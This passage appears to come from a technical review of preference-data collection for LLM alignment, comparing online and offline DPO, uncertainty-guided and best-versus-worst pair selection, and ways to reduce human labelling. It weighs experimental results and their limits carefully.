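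The proof assumes that the policy is of a simple kind and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so its numbers do not apply to real language models. Online training still depends on what the policy generates, as the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes.

### Early comparisons of online and offline training

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made DPO online by adding a judge. At each step, the policy generated two answers to each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and DPO updated the policy on the resulting preference. The policy was PaLM 2 extra-small, and the judge was PaLM 2 large. For comparison, they ran ordinary DPO on stored human labels.

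Human raters preferred the online DPO policy's summaries 64% of the time and the offline policy's 8% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. Online DPO also won on helpful dialogue, by 59% to 20%, and on harmless dialogue, by 60% to 4%. When raters compared summaries from four policies at once, they chose online DPO 58% of the time and offline DPO, RLAIF and RLHF 7% of the time or less each.

Online training reached a higher quality in these results, but it used more labels. The offline policy's win rate fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, and the online policy overtook it only after 4,000. With 128 prompts per step, the judge had by then supplied about 512,000 labels, several times the 92,000 pairs that Lee and colleagues used for the same task. The comparison also changed the labeller from people to a judge.

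Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline methods using the same labels. A model with 11 billion parameters labelled four datasets in place of human raters. The offline method trained the policy directly on these labels. The online method used them to train a smaller preference model, which then compared the current policy's answers. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, the online method generally won more comparisons, and its best result was higher on all four datasets.

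To find out why, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on the same pairs in random order. On most of the datasets, this was hardly better than ordinary offline training, so the advantage of online training came from showing the policy each pair while it was writing similar answers. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that labels can be slightly out of date. Offline training on pairs written by the final, much better policy did not help. It worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting policy.

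On chat data, however, the shuffled pairs came close to the online result, and they matched it on several datasets when the policy simply learned to imitate the winning answers. The models were also from the older T5 family, but *CroCo* (2026) offers newer evidence that the source of the answers matters. Training EuroLLM-9B on preference pairs written by another model, aya-3B, raised its scores by at most 1.7 points and often not at all, well short of the results with its own answers.

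Kim and colleagues also compared the two approaches on Llama 3 8B, with a reward model as the labeller. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark with an AI judge and a correction for length, started at 32.0%. Three offline passes over one set of labels raised it to 41.3%. Three online rounds, each with new labels, raised it to 45.4% but used three times as many labels. After one round, with the same number of labels as the offline run, the online policy had reached only 39.8%. A fair test of data efficiency therefore has to plot performance against the number of labels.

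### Four ways to use up to 200,000 labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, made at Google DeepMind. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback replaced human raters. It scored both answers, used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the scores into each answer's probability of winning, and drew the winner at random according to those probabilities, so the labels were noisy, as human labels are. This reward model has the role of a judge in RLAIF, although the researchers describe it as a simulator of people.

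The experiments used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, with one label per prompt, collected in batches of 64. The simulator compared each trained policy's answers with the starting policy's on 1,000 other prompts. A trained policy's win rate was the average probability that its answer would win.

| Algorithm | Source of the labelled answers | When the models change |
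|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | The latest policy, renewed every 25,600 labels | After every 25,600 labels, when both models train again from their starting points on all labels so far |
| Online | The current policy | After every 64 labels |
| Online with uncertainty-guided choice | The current policy, with an ensemble choosing the pair | After every 64 labels |

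In the plain online algorithm, the policy generates 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the simulator compares two randomly chosen answers for each prompt. The reward model learns from these 64 comparisons and then scores all the answers. For each prompt, the policy learns from the labelled pair and from the pair with the highest and lowest scores. It then generates 16 answers to each of another 64 prompts, which receive no labels. For each of these prompts, it learns from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as one pair, and from the second-highest and second-lowest as another.

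The policy thus writes 32 answers for every label, and the reward model scores them all. A run with 20,000 labels produces 640,000 answers, each of which would need its own judge call if the judge supplied the reward directly. The reward model also keeps learning from recent answers, which should slow the loss of accuracy that Tang and colleagues saw in a fixed preference model as the policy changed.

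Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without a reward model, as Guo and colleagues had done. Their best version did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online algorithm with a reward model.

### The update rule and the small constant

The policy update is a variant of REINFORCE. For an answer $y$ and the other answer in its pair, $y'$, the parameters $\theta$ move in the direction

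$$\Big(p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\;-\;\beta \sum_{\ell}\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<\ell})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<\ell})\big).$$

Here $p$ is the reward model's probability that $y$ beats $y'$, and $y_{<\ell}$ is the part of the answer before token $\ell$. Each pair appears twice, once in each order. In the earlier example, the reward model gave the Ramaphosa answer a 0.69 chance of winning. Without $\epsilon$, the update would make that answer more likely with a weight of 0.19 and the Zuma answer less likely with the same weight.

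The KL penalty compares the policy with $\bar\pi$, whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's recent parameters. Because $\bar\pi$ moves with the policy, the penalty mainly limits sudden changes rather than the total distance from the initial policy.

The researchers call the small positive constant $\epsilon$ an affirmative nudge. With an illustrative value of 0.02, the weights in the example become +0.21 and −0.17. Without the nudge, the policy improved for a while during online training, and then its win rate collapsed. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse, and stopping early avoided it, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

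The paper does not explain why the nudge works. In textbook REINFORCE, adding a constant to every reward does not change the average update. But here the policy draws each token of a training answer from only its five most likely tokens. Slightly raising the probability of every sampled answer may therefore take probability away from unlikely tokens that the policy never draws in training, which would help keep its text coherent. The published experiments do not test this conjecture.

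### Measuring uncertainty with an ensemble

The fourth algorithm searches for the pair of answers whose label would be most informative, instead of choosing two answers at random. It builds on *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), which used uncertainty to choose queries while training a reward model but kept the policy fixed.

Asghari and colleagues added an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model to estimate uncertainty. All take the main network's internal representation of an answer as input, so together they add less than 5% to its parameters. Each member combines a network that learns from the labels with a random one that never changes. The random networks make the members' predictions differ at first. As labels accumulate, the predictions converge for answers similar to the labelled ones, but can still differ for unfamiliar ones.

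Sixteen answers form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every member of the ensemble predicts the probability that one answer will win, and the algorithm sends the simulator the pair for which these predictions vary most:

$$(y_*, y'_*) = \arg\max_{y,\,y'}\; \mathrm{Var}_{z}\big[\,p_z(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big], \qquad z = 1,\dots,100.$$

The variance distinguishes two cases with the same average prediction. If all 100 members predict a probability of 0.5, meaning the answers are about equally good, the variance is zero and a label would add little information. If half predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.16 and a label would show which half is closer to the truth.

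One example in the paper asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a choice between them would give information about the right answer. Other rules can select pairs from a fixed dataset, but here the candidates change with the policy.

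### The measured gain and the projected one

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the uncertainty-guided algorithm matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Periodic and plain online training also outperformed offline training, but by a smaller margin. The researchers note that earlier work on choosing informative labels had reported two- to fivefold gains.

They also projected a 1,000-fold gain at one million labels. For this, they fitted the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels with the formula

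$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for the two algorithms. At $n = a$, the policy wins half of its comparisons. Each tenfold increase in labels then multiplies the remaining distance from a 100% win rate by $10^{-b}$. If $b$ is larger for the uncertainty-guided algorithm, its advantage grows with the number of labels, in proportion to

$$n^{\,b_{\text{guided}}/b_{\text{offline}}-1}.$$

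If the gain is 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at one million, as in the paper's figures, the ratio of the two exponents is about 2.2. The projected gain is sensitive to this ratio. Starting from the same tenfold gain, a ratio of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230 at one million labels, and 2.5 would give about 3,500.

The 1,000-fold gain is a projection. It compares the guided algorithm at one million labels with offline training at one billion, but the experiments stopped at 200,000, so the offline curve is extended 5,000-fold. The formula also assumes that, with enough labels, either algorithm would beat the starting policy every time. If offline training levels off before it matches the guided algorithm, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the ratio would be meaningless. If the guided algorithm levels off, the gain would be smaller than projected.

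### How strong the evidence is

The tenfold gain was measured, but the same simulator supplied the labels and judged the results, so a model could also score higher by learning the simulator's mistakes. Asghari and colleagues published no human ratings or results from a different judge that would show how much this affected the gain.

The researchers also designed the offline baseline themselves, and it differs from the online algorithms in more than the timing of its labels. Its update rule had no nudge, and its policy learned from two random answers per prompt, while the online policies also learned from the best and worst of 16. A fixed reward model could have picked the best and worst of 16 without extra labels, so some of the gap between offline and online training may come from this better use of the reward model. The comparison between the two online algorithms is easier to interpret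 because they differ mainly in how they choose the pair to label.

The results would be difficult to replicate. The researchers state that they did not intend to give enough detail for others to do so. They do not report the size of the nudge or the strength of the penalty, and the prompts come from an internal collection. The label count leaves out the simulator's verdicts during development. For example, the offline algorithm saved a version of the policy every 160 batches and kept the one with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts. Choosing a version this way takes about 20,000 verdicts for a full run, as many as the guided algorithm's labels.

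The guided algorithm samples 32 answers per label, compared with four for offline training. But it needs so many fewer labels to reach the same performance that the total numbers of answers are similar. If offline training also uses 64 prompts per policy update, the guided run samples at most 640,000 answers and the offline run about 800,000. The guided algorithm can therefore save labels without sampling more answers, though updating the reward model and its ensemble adds some work.

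The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, similarly describes the gain within the simulator as solid, but notes that the 1,000-fold figure is an extrapolation and that the result may not hold with real annotators, other prompts or stronger models.

### A related test with other models

The closest independent test is *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), from RMIT University in Australia. It also updates an ensemble of reward models online, with 20 members and 20 answers per prompt, but its algorithm differs from DeepMind's. Each member votes for the best of the 20 answers. If the votes are divided, a larger reward model labels a pair. If they mostly agree, the ensemble supplies the label, which avoids a call to the larger model. DPO then trains the policy on both kinds of label, while the ensemble learns only from the larger model's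 labels.

Of 6,381 ensemble labels checked, 76% matched what the larger model would have chosen. The policy did worse for the same number of labels when the researchers sent the same share of prompts to the larger model at random, instead of using the ensemble's votes to choose them.

The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the number of labels from the larger model. The baseline here is online DPO, so the comparison tests how to use online labels rather than whether to collect them online.

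| Policy | Before training | Online DPO | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000 labels) | 11.7% (27,300 labels) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000 labels) | 15.3% (31,500 labels) |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400 labels) | 44.4% (18,300 labels) |

AERO did better than online DPO with less than half the labels. Its first checkpoint matched online DPO's final result with 6,800 labels on Qwen and 6,600 on Llama 3 8B, about a ninth and a sixth of the labels online DPO used. These are single runs, but AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, so the scores do not come from the model that supplied the labels.

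On Arena Hard, the advantage disappeared. After a correction for length and formatting, Llama 3 8B scored 17.0% before training, 17.7% after online DPO and 17.2% after AERO, with margins of error of more than a point. This benchmark gives no clear evidence that either method improved the policy or that one was more efficient than the other.

AERO used fewer labels than online DPO but more computation. Over three runs with the smallest policy, AERO used 81,800 labels, 3.84 million sampled answers and about 160 GPU-hours, while online DPO used 192,000 labels, 384,000 answers and about 67 GPU-hours. If a GPU-hour costs two dollars, AERO's extra computation cost about $1.70 for every thousand labels saved. A thousand human labels cost $1,000 or more, so the extra computation is easily worthwhile with human raters. A thousand judge verdicts cost between 2 cents and about seven dollars at the 2026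 prices given earlier. For most judges in that range, buying more labels would be cheaper than avoiding them, unless the extra computation also produces a better policy.

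## Choosing which answers to compare

A team that samples many answers to each prompt may be able to label only one of the possible pairs. Active learning uses a model's current predictions to pick the comparisons that should help most. Researchers have found conflicting results about which comparisons those are. The best choice may depend largely on whether the labelled pairs train a reward model or the policy directly.

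### Three rules for choosing a pair

Suppose five models have answered the same prompt, and an ensemble of reward models gives each answer a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty.

| Answer | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | ±0.3 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| B | 1.8 | ±0.4 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| C | 0.2 | ±1.0 | −0.8 to 1.2 |
| D | −0.2 | ±1.1 | −1.3 to 0.9 |
| E | −2.0 | ±0.3 | −2.3 to −1.7 |

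The rule often called infomax picks the most uncertain pair, which here is C and D. Given their ranges, the Bradley-Terry probability that C beats D could be from 0.15 to 0.92, a wider span than for any other pair.

A rule that picks two answers likely to be the best chooses A and B. Double Thompson sampling, the usual version, draws a random score for each answer from that answer's range and picks the answer with the highest score. It then redraws the scores until a different answer scores highest, and picks that one. It never picks C, because C's entire range is below B's.

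A rule that pairs a probable best answer with a probable worst one will compare A or B with E. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the highest-scoring answer from one random draw and the lowest-scoring answer from another. DeltaUCB chooses A and E because their ranges allow the largest gap, 4.6.

Labelling A against E can be useful in DPO even though the predicted scores already give A a 98% chance of winning. The policy trains on the answers themselves, learning to write more like A and less like E, and the label only determines which of the two it learns to imitate.

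### Thirty models and one judge

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared these rules on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Thirty open-weight models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answered every prompt. An ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen reward model predicted the answers' scores, and the rule being tested picked two answers. The judge, Qwen3 235B, then rated both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, using the probability-weighted average described earlier. The answer with the higher mean rating was labeled as preferred. After every 64 prompts, the ensemble was retrained on the labels collected so far.

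The judge rated answers without reasoning first. When it reasoned first, it usually put all its probability on a single rating, so 11% of pairs tied, and it was about 15 times slower.

The researchers used each finished dataset to train two models from the same 8-billion-parameter starting point, a policy (with DPO) and a reward model. They tested the policy on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2, and the reward model on RewardBench 2. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The fourth column excludes AlpacaEval 2 because that benchmark dominates the policy's average.

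| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Policy, all four tests | Policy, without AlpacaEval 2 | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four against another of the four | 4 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 28.7 |
| Most uncertain pair (infomax) | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two probable best (double Thompson sampling) | 2 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 22.4 |
| Two probable best (MaxMinLCB) | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 23.0 |
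| Probable best and worst (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 31.2 |
| Probable best and worst (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 33.9 |
| Judged best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 5.2 | 31.8 |
| Large model over small model | 0 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 10.0 |

For DPO, the most uncertain pairs were worse than random ones. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 best-and-worst pairs beat policies trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the best-of-four rule, by infomax or by either of the two-best rules. Reward models improved more gradually, and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on a full dataset collected without active selection.

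The judge's ratings suggest why. In random pairs, the winner averaged 4.5 and the loser 3.6. Double Thompson sampling found excellent answers, but the winner averaged 4.9 and the loser 4.6, which left little contrast to learn from. With infomax, the averages were only 3.7 and 3.2. Infomax selects for uncertainty, so it kept choosing the small models, which were erratic, over the largest ones, which were reliably good. DRTS paired a good winner, averaging 4.8, with a bad loser, averaging 2.0.

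With DPO, the policy gained an average of 11.4 points over five random seeds when DRTS chose the pairs and 10.1 when DeltaUCB did, more than twice the gain from random pairs. On three other sets of prompts, the gains with both rules were also two to three times those from random pairs.

The advantage for reward models is doubtful. Over the five seeds, the reward model gained 27.7 points with DRTS and 28.2 with DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 for random pairs. The researchers had tried a grid of 12 settings for each ensemble-based rule and kept the one that did best on RewardBench 2, the same test they reported, while random choice had no settings to tune. However, the repeated runs may have used settings meant for DPO, so they don't rule out a real advantage.

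The results also depend on the training method. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, training on the full set of random pairs gained 16.6 points and DRTS gained 18.1, a difference close to the noise. DRTS still got near its best result with far fewer pairs. With IPO, another relative of DPO, infomax reduced the policy's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to almost zero.

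Best-and-worst selection saves labels but needs more sampled answers per prompt. Generating all the answers took about 600 GPU-hours. Judging them all, which the researchers did in advance to make the comparisons easier, took about another 600. In ordinary use, 10,000 DRTS pairs would take roughly 100 GPU-hours for generation, 7 for judging and 5 for the ensemble. Sixty thousand random pairs would take about 40 GPU-hours for generation, because only two models have to answer each prompt, and 40 for judging. With an AI judge, the 10,000 selected pairs take somewhat more compute than the 60,000 random ones but train a better policy. With human labels at a dollar each, the selected pairs would save $50,000 in labeling.

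### Pairs that need no judge

If the better answer is predictable, a team may not need a judge to identify it. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy can learn from the difference between two answers even when neither is better than what it already writes.

The first test used a feature that is easy to count, bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised the average to 81, because the policy had learned to add headings rather than to write three.

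The researchers then trained Tülu 3 8B SFT, the model that Melikidze and colleagues later started from. They used answers from Qwen 2.5 3B as the winners and answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the losers, without having a judge check them. This raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, with answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels, raised it to 63.0. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and training on its labels for those pairs instead raised the average to 62.9.

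A proof for logistic regression gives some intuition. Suppose two teachers label the same examples, and the student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's labels. Each update moves the student's parameters roughly along the difference between the teachers' parameters. Because the stronger teacher is closer to the truth, that difference points partly towards the truth, even if both teachers are worse than the student. In a model with many parameters, the rest of the difference is usually almost unrelated to the student's errors, but it still adds up over many updates, so training has to stop in time.

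The method has limits even with DPO. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the average quality gap between the two models' answers grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the policy to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse than before training. The researchers suspect that DPO lowered the probability of both answers, which does harm when both are much better than the policy's own.

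Melikidze and colleagues tested the idea by treating Qwen3 32B's answers as better than Qwen3 0.6B's. This worked very well with DPO, but the reward model gained only 10.0 points, far less than with random pairs. With IPO and SimPO, the policy also gained less than with random pairs. They attribute the smaller gains to a lack of diversity, since the same two models wrote every pair. A reward model could fit such labels by learning to recognise the larger model's style, though no experiment has tested this. The method also requires a model family whose larger members are clearly better at the task, which may not exist for a specialised field.

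### How large the gap should be

Pairing the answers with the largest score gap does not always work best. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes sampling 200 answers per prompt and pairing one about two standard deviations above the mean score with one about two below. For Llama 3 8B, this beat pairing the best answer with the worst by about three points on a length-corrected win rate, while pairs with small gaps did poorly. Requiring a large gap also discards data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum gap from one rating point to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815.

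Pairs with a small gap in quality are more likely to have the wrong label. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20–30% of the pairs in popular datasets, a reward model does not score the chosen answer above the rejected one. Yet *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) found that difficult pairs, meaning those whose answers a DPO-trained model separates only weakly, trained better models than pairs selected for a large margin. These findings may be compatible, because a pair can have a large gap in quality and still be difficult by that measure.

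### Why the DeepMind result differs

In the DeepMind experiments described earlier, choosing the pair on which an ensemble disagreed most was clearly better than choosing at random. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a similar rule did worse than random choice for DPO, though the experiments differ in several ways.

| Experiment | Source of the answers | What the labelled pairs train | Measure of success | Result |
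|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 100 from one fixed model | A reward model that picks the best answer | Win rate, judged by the labeller | Two probable best beat most uncertain |
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 from the current policy | A reward model that trains the policy, and the policy itself | Win rate, judged by the labeller | Most uncertain beat random |
| Melikidze and colleagues, DPO | One from each of 30 models | The policy | Four benchmarks | Best-and-worst won, most uncertain lost to random |
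| Melikidze and colleagues, reward model | One from each of 30 models | A reward model | RewardBench 2 | Most uncertain about equal to random |

The most important difference is probably the use of a reward model. In DPO, a chosen pair has to be both worth asking the judge to label and a good training example for the policy. Asghari and colleagues partly separated these roles by also training their policy on best-and-worst pairs that the reward model picked without new labels.

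The source of the answers may also matter. When 30 models of very different quality supply the candidates, selecting for uncertainty favors answers from the small, erratic models. Sixteen answers from one policy should be closer in quality, so an uncertain pair need not be a poor one. The best-and-worst rule, by contrast, seems to need a mixed pool. When Melikidze and colleagues let DRTS choose only among the 15 largest models, the policy's gain fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 9.0 points, using a third as many sampled answers as the full pool.

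*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness when all the answers came from the current policy. The study trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters using online DPO. Its selection rule kept the prompts for which the policy's answers were most uncertain, then chose the answer pairs from those prompts with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. The rule did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help prevent collapse. In harmlessness training with Gemma 2B, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs, because some runs failed badly, but did not fall with selected pairs.

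The measure of success could also explain part of the conflict. A win rate judged by the labeller has the weakness noted earlier, and the benchmarks mostly test something else. The measure may explain why comparing two answers that were each probably the best worked so well for Dwaracherla and colleagues. Their reward model had to find the best of many answers, so labels on answers already known to be bad were of little use. RewardBench 2 also tests whether a reward model can reject bad answers, which the model can hardly learn from pairs of excellent ones.

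All these explanations fit the results, but none of the experiments isolates them. A direct test would be to train one policy with DPO on the uncertain pairs from *ActiveUltraFeedback*, and another by reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to the same pairs. Each policy would then be compared with one trained the same way using random pairs. If only the reinforcement learning policy improved on its control, the use of a reward model would explain the conflict. Repeating the test with answers from a single policy would show how much the source of the answers matters.

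### What theory guarantees

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, studied how many labels it takes to learn the right winner for every pair in a fixed pool. They describe each pair by a list of $d$ features, $z$, and assume that the true score gap is a weighted sum of these, $z^\top\theta^*$. After some labels, the estimated gap is $z^\top\hat\theta$, with a margin of error $D(z)$. Their simpler algorithm next labels the pair with the largest

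$$D(z) - |z^\top\hat\theta|.$$

This quantity is positive only if the plausible range for the gap includes zero, meaning either answer could be better. In the example with five answers, if $D$ is the sum of the two uncertainties, the quantity is 1.7 for C and D, 0.5 for A and B, and −3.4 for A and E. The rule would leave A and E unlabelled, although that kind of pair helped DPO most.

Suppose there are $d$ unrelated pairs, one with a small true gap $\varepsilon$ and the rest with a gap of 1. Finding the winner of the close pair takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels. A method that keeps all margins of error equal uses that many on every pair, or $d/\varepsilon^2$ in total. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labelling the clear pairs early and needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a gap of 0.1, this is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The calculation assumes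 that repeated labels of the same pair have independent errors, which is false for a judge model that repeats its verdicts.

A second, more elaborate algorithm has a more general proven bound. The bound's main term depends on how close the pairs in the pool really are, and no reliable method can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors and a constant that grows if some preferences are very one-sided. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, choosing pairs with the simpler rule produced a more accurate reward model than five alternatives, including random choice. Only the final layer was trained on the labels, as the theory assumes. It is still unknown how much a better reward model of this kind improves the final policy.

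Other results suggest that seeking out uncertain answers may be unnecessary when training includes a KL penalty. Without the penalty, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy can take on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels. With it, and with data that cover the best policy's answers, the order is $1/\varepsilon$, or 100 instead of 10,000 for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that greedy sampling, which follows the current estimates with no bonus for uncertain answers, is provably efficient in this setting. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends such guarantees to other penalties. It shows that with greedy sampling, the total shortfall from the best policy grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds, provided the answers vary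 enough in their features. The bound weakens as the penalty gets smaller, and it contains a factor of $d^4$, which is 100 million when the number of features $d$ is 100, so it describes how the need for labels grows but a team could not use it to set a labelling budget.

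## How much human labelling is still needed

Choosing pairs well reduces the number of labels needed, but people still have to decide what counts as a good answer. When a judge model does the labelling, people make that decision by writing principles, giving examples, checking results and settling the cases that the judge gets wrong. Researchers have reduced each of these tasks, in some experiments to writing a single sentence that describes the task. This works best for preferences that the model already learned in pretraining.

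### What people supplied to Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI used no human labels for harm, but in 2022 Bai and colleagues still relied on people for much of the rest.

| Input | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | None |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | None | 182,831 |
| Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Principles | 16 for revising answers, 16 for comparing them | None |
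| Comparisons for testing the policies | 18,409 | None |

The process began with a model already trained on human helpfulness labels. It answered the provoking prompts, then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. This model then wrote pairs of answers, and a judge picked the less harmful one according to another randomly chosen principle. The researchers trained a single reward model on both these judgements and the human helpfulness comparisons. People also wrote the worked examples that showed the models how to criticise, revise and compare answers.

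The principles were short and fairly improvised. Under one of them, the judge had to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. Using more principles did not make the revised answers less harmful, though it made them more varied.

A list of principles is much easier to change than a set of labels. Some policies that trained for too long became harsh, or reassured users with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers reworded the principles to discourage overreaction, and this seemed to help. In the older human labels for harm, crowdworkers had often preferred evasive answers, so policies trained on those labels became evasive. Correcting this would have meant collecting new labels.

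In the final tests, crowdworkers found the policies trained with AI labels less harmful than equally helpful policies trained with human labels. But for these tests, the researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question. The AI labels followed this newer standard, while the human labels followed an older one, so the result is only weak evidence that the judge labelled better than people.

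### Stretching 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

Written principles help little if nobody can put the preference into words or if the judge misapplies them. In those cases, a team can collect a few hundred human labels and train a small model to imitate them. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, did this with a linear probe, a classifier like those Mukherjee and Sitaram trained on judges. The probe takes the policy's middle-layer activations at the end of an answer and estimates whether people would prefer it. They trained the probe on 500 labelled pairs, used it to label up to 50,000 more, and trained the policy on those.

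To find out how many human labels would work as well as the probe's labels, the researchers trained other policies with DPO on 500 to 5,000 of the original human labels. An AI judge compared these policies' answers with those of the policy trained on the probe's labels, using 500 prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Each cell shows how often the policy trained on the probe's labels won and lost; the remaining comparisons were ties.

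| Policy | Against 500 human labels | Against 1,000 | Against 2,500 | Against 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47% to 29% | 47% to 41% | 35% to 56% | 36% to 57% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38% to 38% | 33% to 39% | 30% to 56% | 26% to 66% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% to 30% | 40% to 34% | 33% to 51% | 27% to 62% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34% to 30% | 36% to 30% | 30% to 43% | 27% to 59% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 28% to 30% | 29% to 27% | 15% to 47% | 13% to 60% |

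Galatolo and Beloucif estimate that direct training overtakes the probe at between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. For Gemma, direct training was already slightly ahead at 1,000. With 500 labels, the probe therefore performs about as well as direct training with perhaps two to five times as many.

The earlier formula for random errors gives a similar figure. The probe agreed with the dataset's labels on 57% to 62% of pairs. If its mistakes were random, each of its labels would be worth $(2a-1)^2$ of an original label, where $a$ is the agreement rate, so 50,000 probe labels would be worth about 1,000 to 2,900 original ones. A probe's mistakes are unlikely to be purely random, so the close match may be partly luck.

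The researchers argue that 57% to 62% is near the limit, because people agree with each other on only about 63% of these pairs. The true limit is higher, about 75% by the earlier calculation for human disagreement.

The probe's mistakes hurt DPO more than the other training methods, so the crossover might come later with one of those. The paper recommends IPO. With IPO, the 14-billion-parameter policy trained on probe labels beat one trained on all 50,000 human labels in 85% of comparisons. This is weak evidence that the probe's labels were good, because on the study's two other datasets, policies trained with IPO on probe labels lost to policies trained on random labels in all ten comparisons. Some of the IPO runs probably went wrong for reasons unrelated to the labels.

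A probe is also not always the best use of 500 labels. On Nectar, a dataset of chat answers, the probe was right about 75% of the time. Lightly fine-tuning the same small model on the same labels raised accuracy to 86%, and a 14-billion-parameter model used as an ordinary judge reached 90% without any labels. On HH-RLHF, however, that judge matched only 47% of the labels, which is worse than guessing.

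### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

If a judge model labels most pairs correctly, humans need to label only the rest, provided those pairs can be identified. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to look for them. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers train the reward model on those labels. For each training pair, they then calculate how much higher the reward model scores the response GPT-4o labelled as better than the one it labelled as worse.

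Suppose GPT-4o had wrongly preferred the Zuma answer in the earlier example. If most of its other labels were sound, the reward model might still give the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.4. The score of the answer GPT-4o preferred minus the score of the other would then be −0.8, which suggests that the label is wrong. A large positive gap suggests that the label is right.

The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends the pairs with the next most negative gaps to human annotators. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the pairs with large positive gaps, leaving out the doubtful pairs that nobody has checked. After several such rounds on a random quarter of the data, the last reward model relabels the whole dataset.

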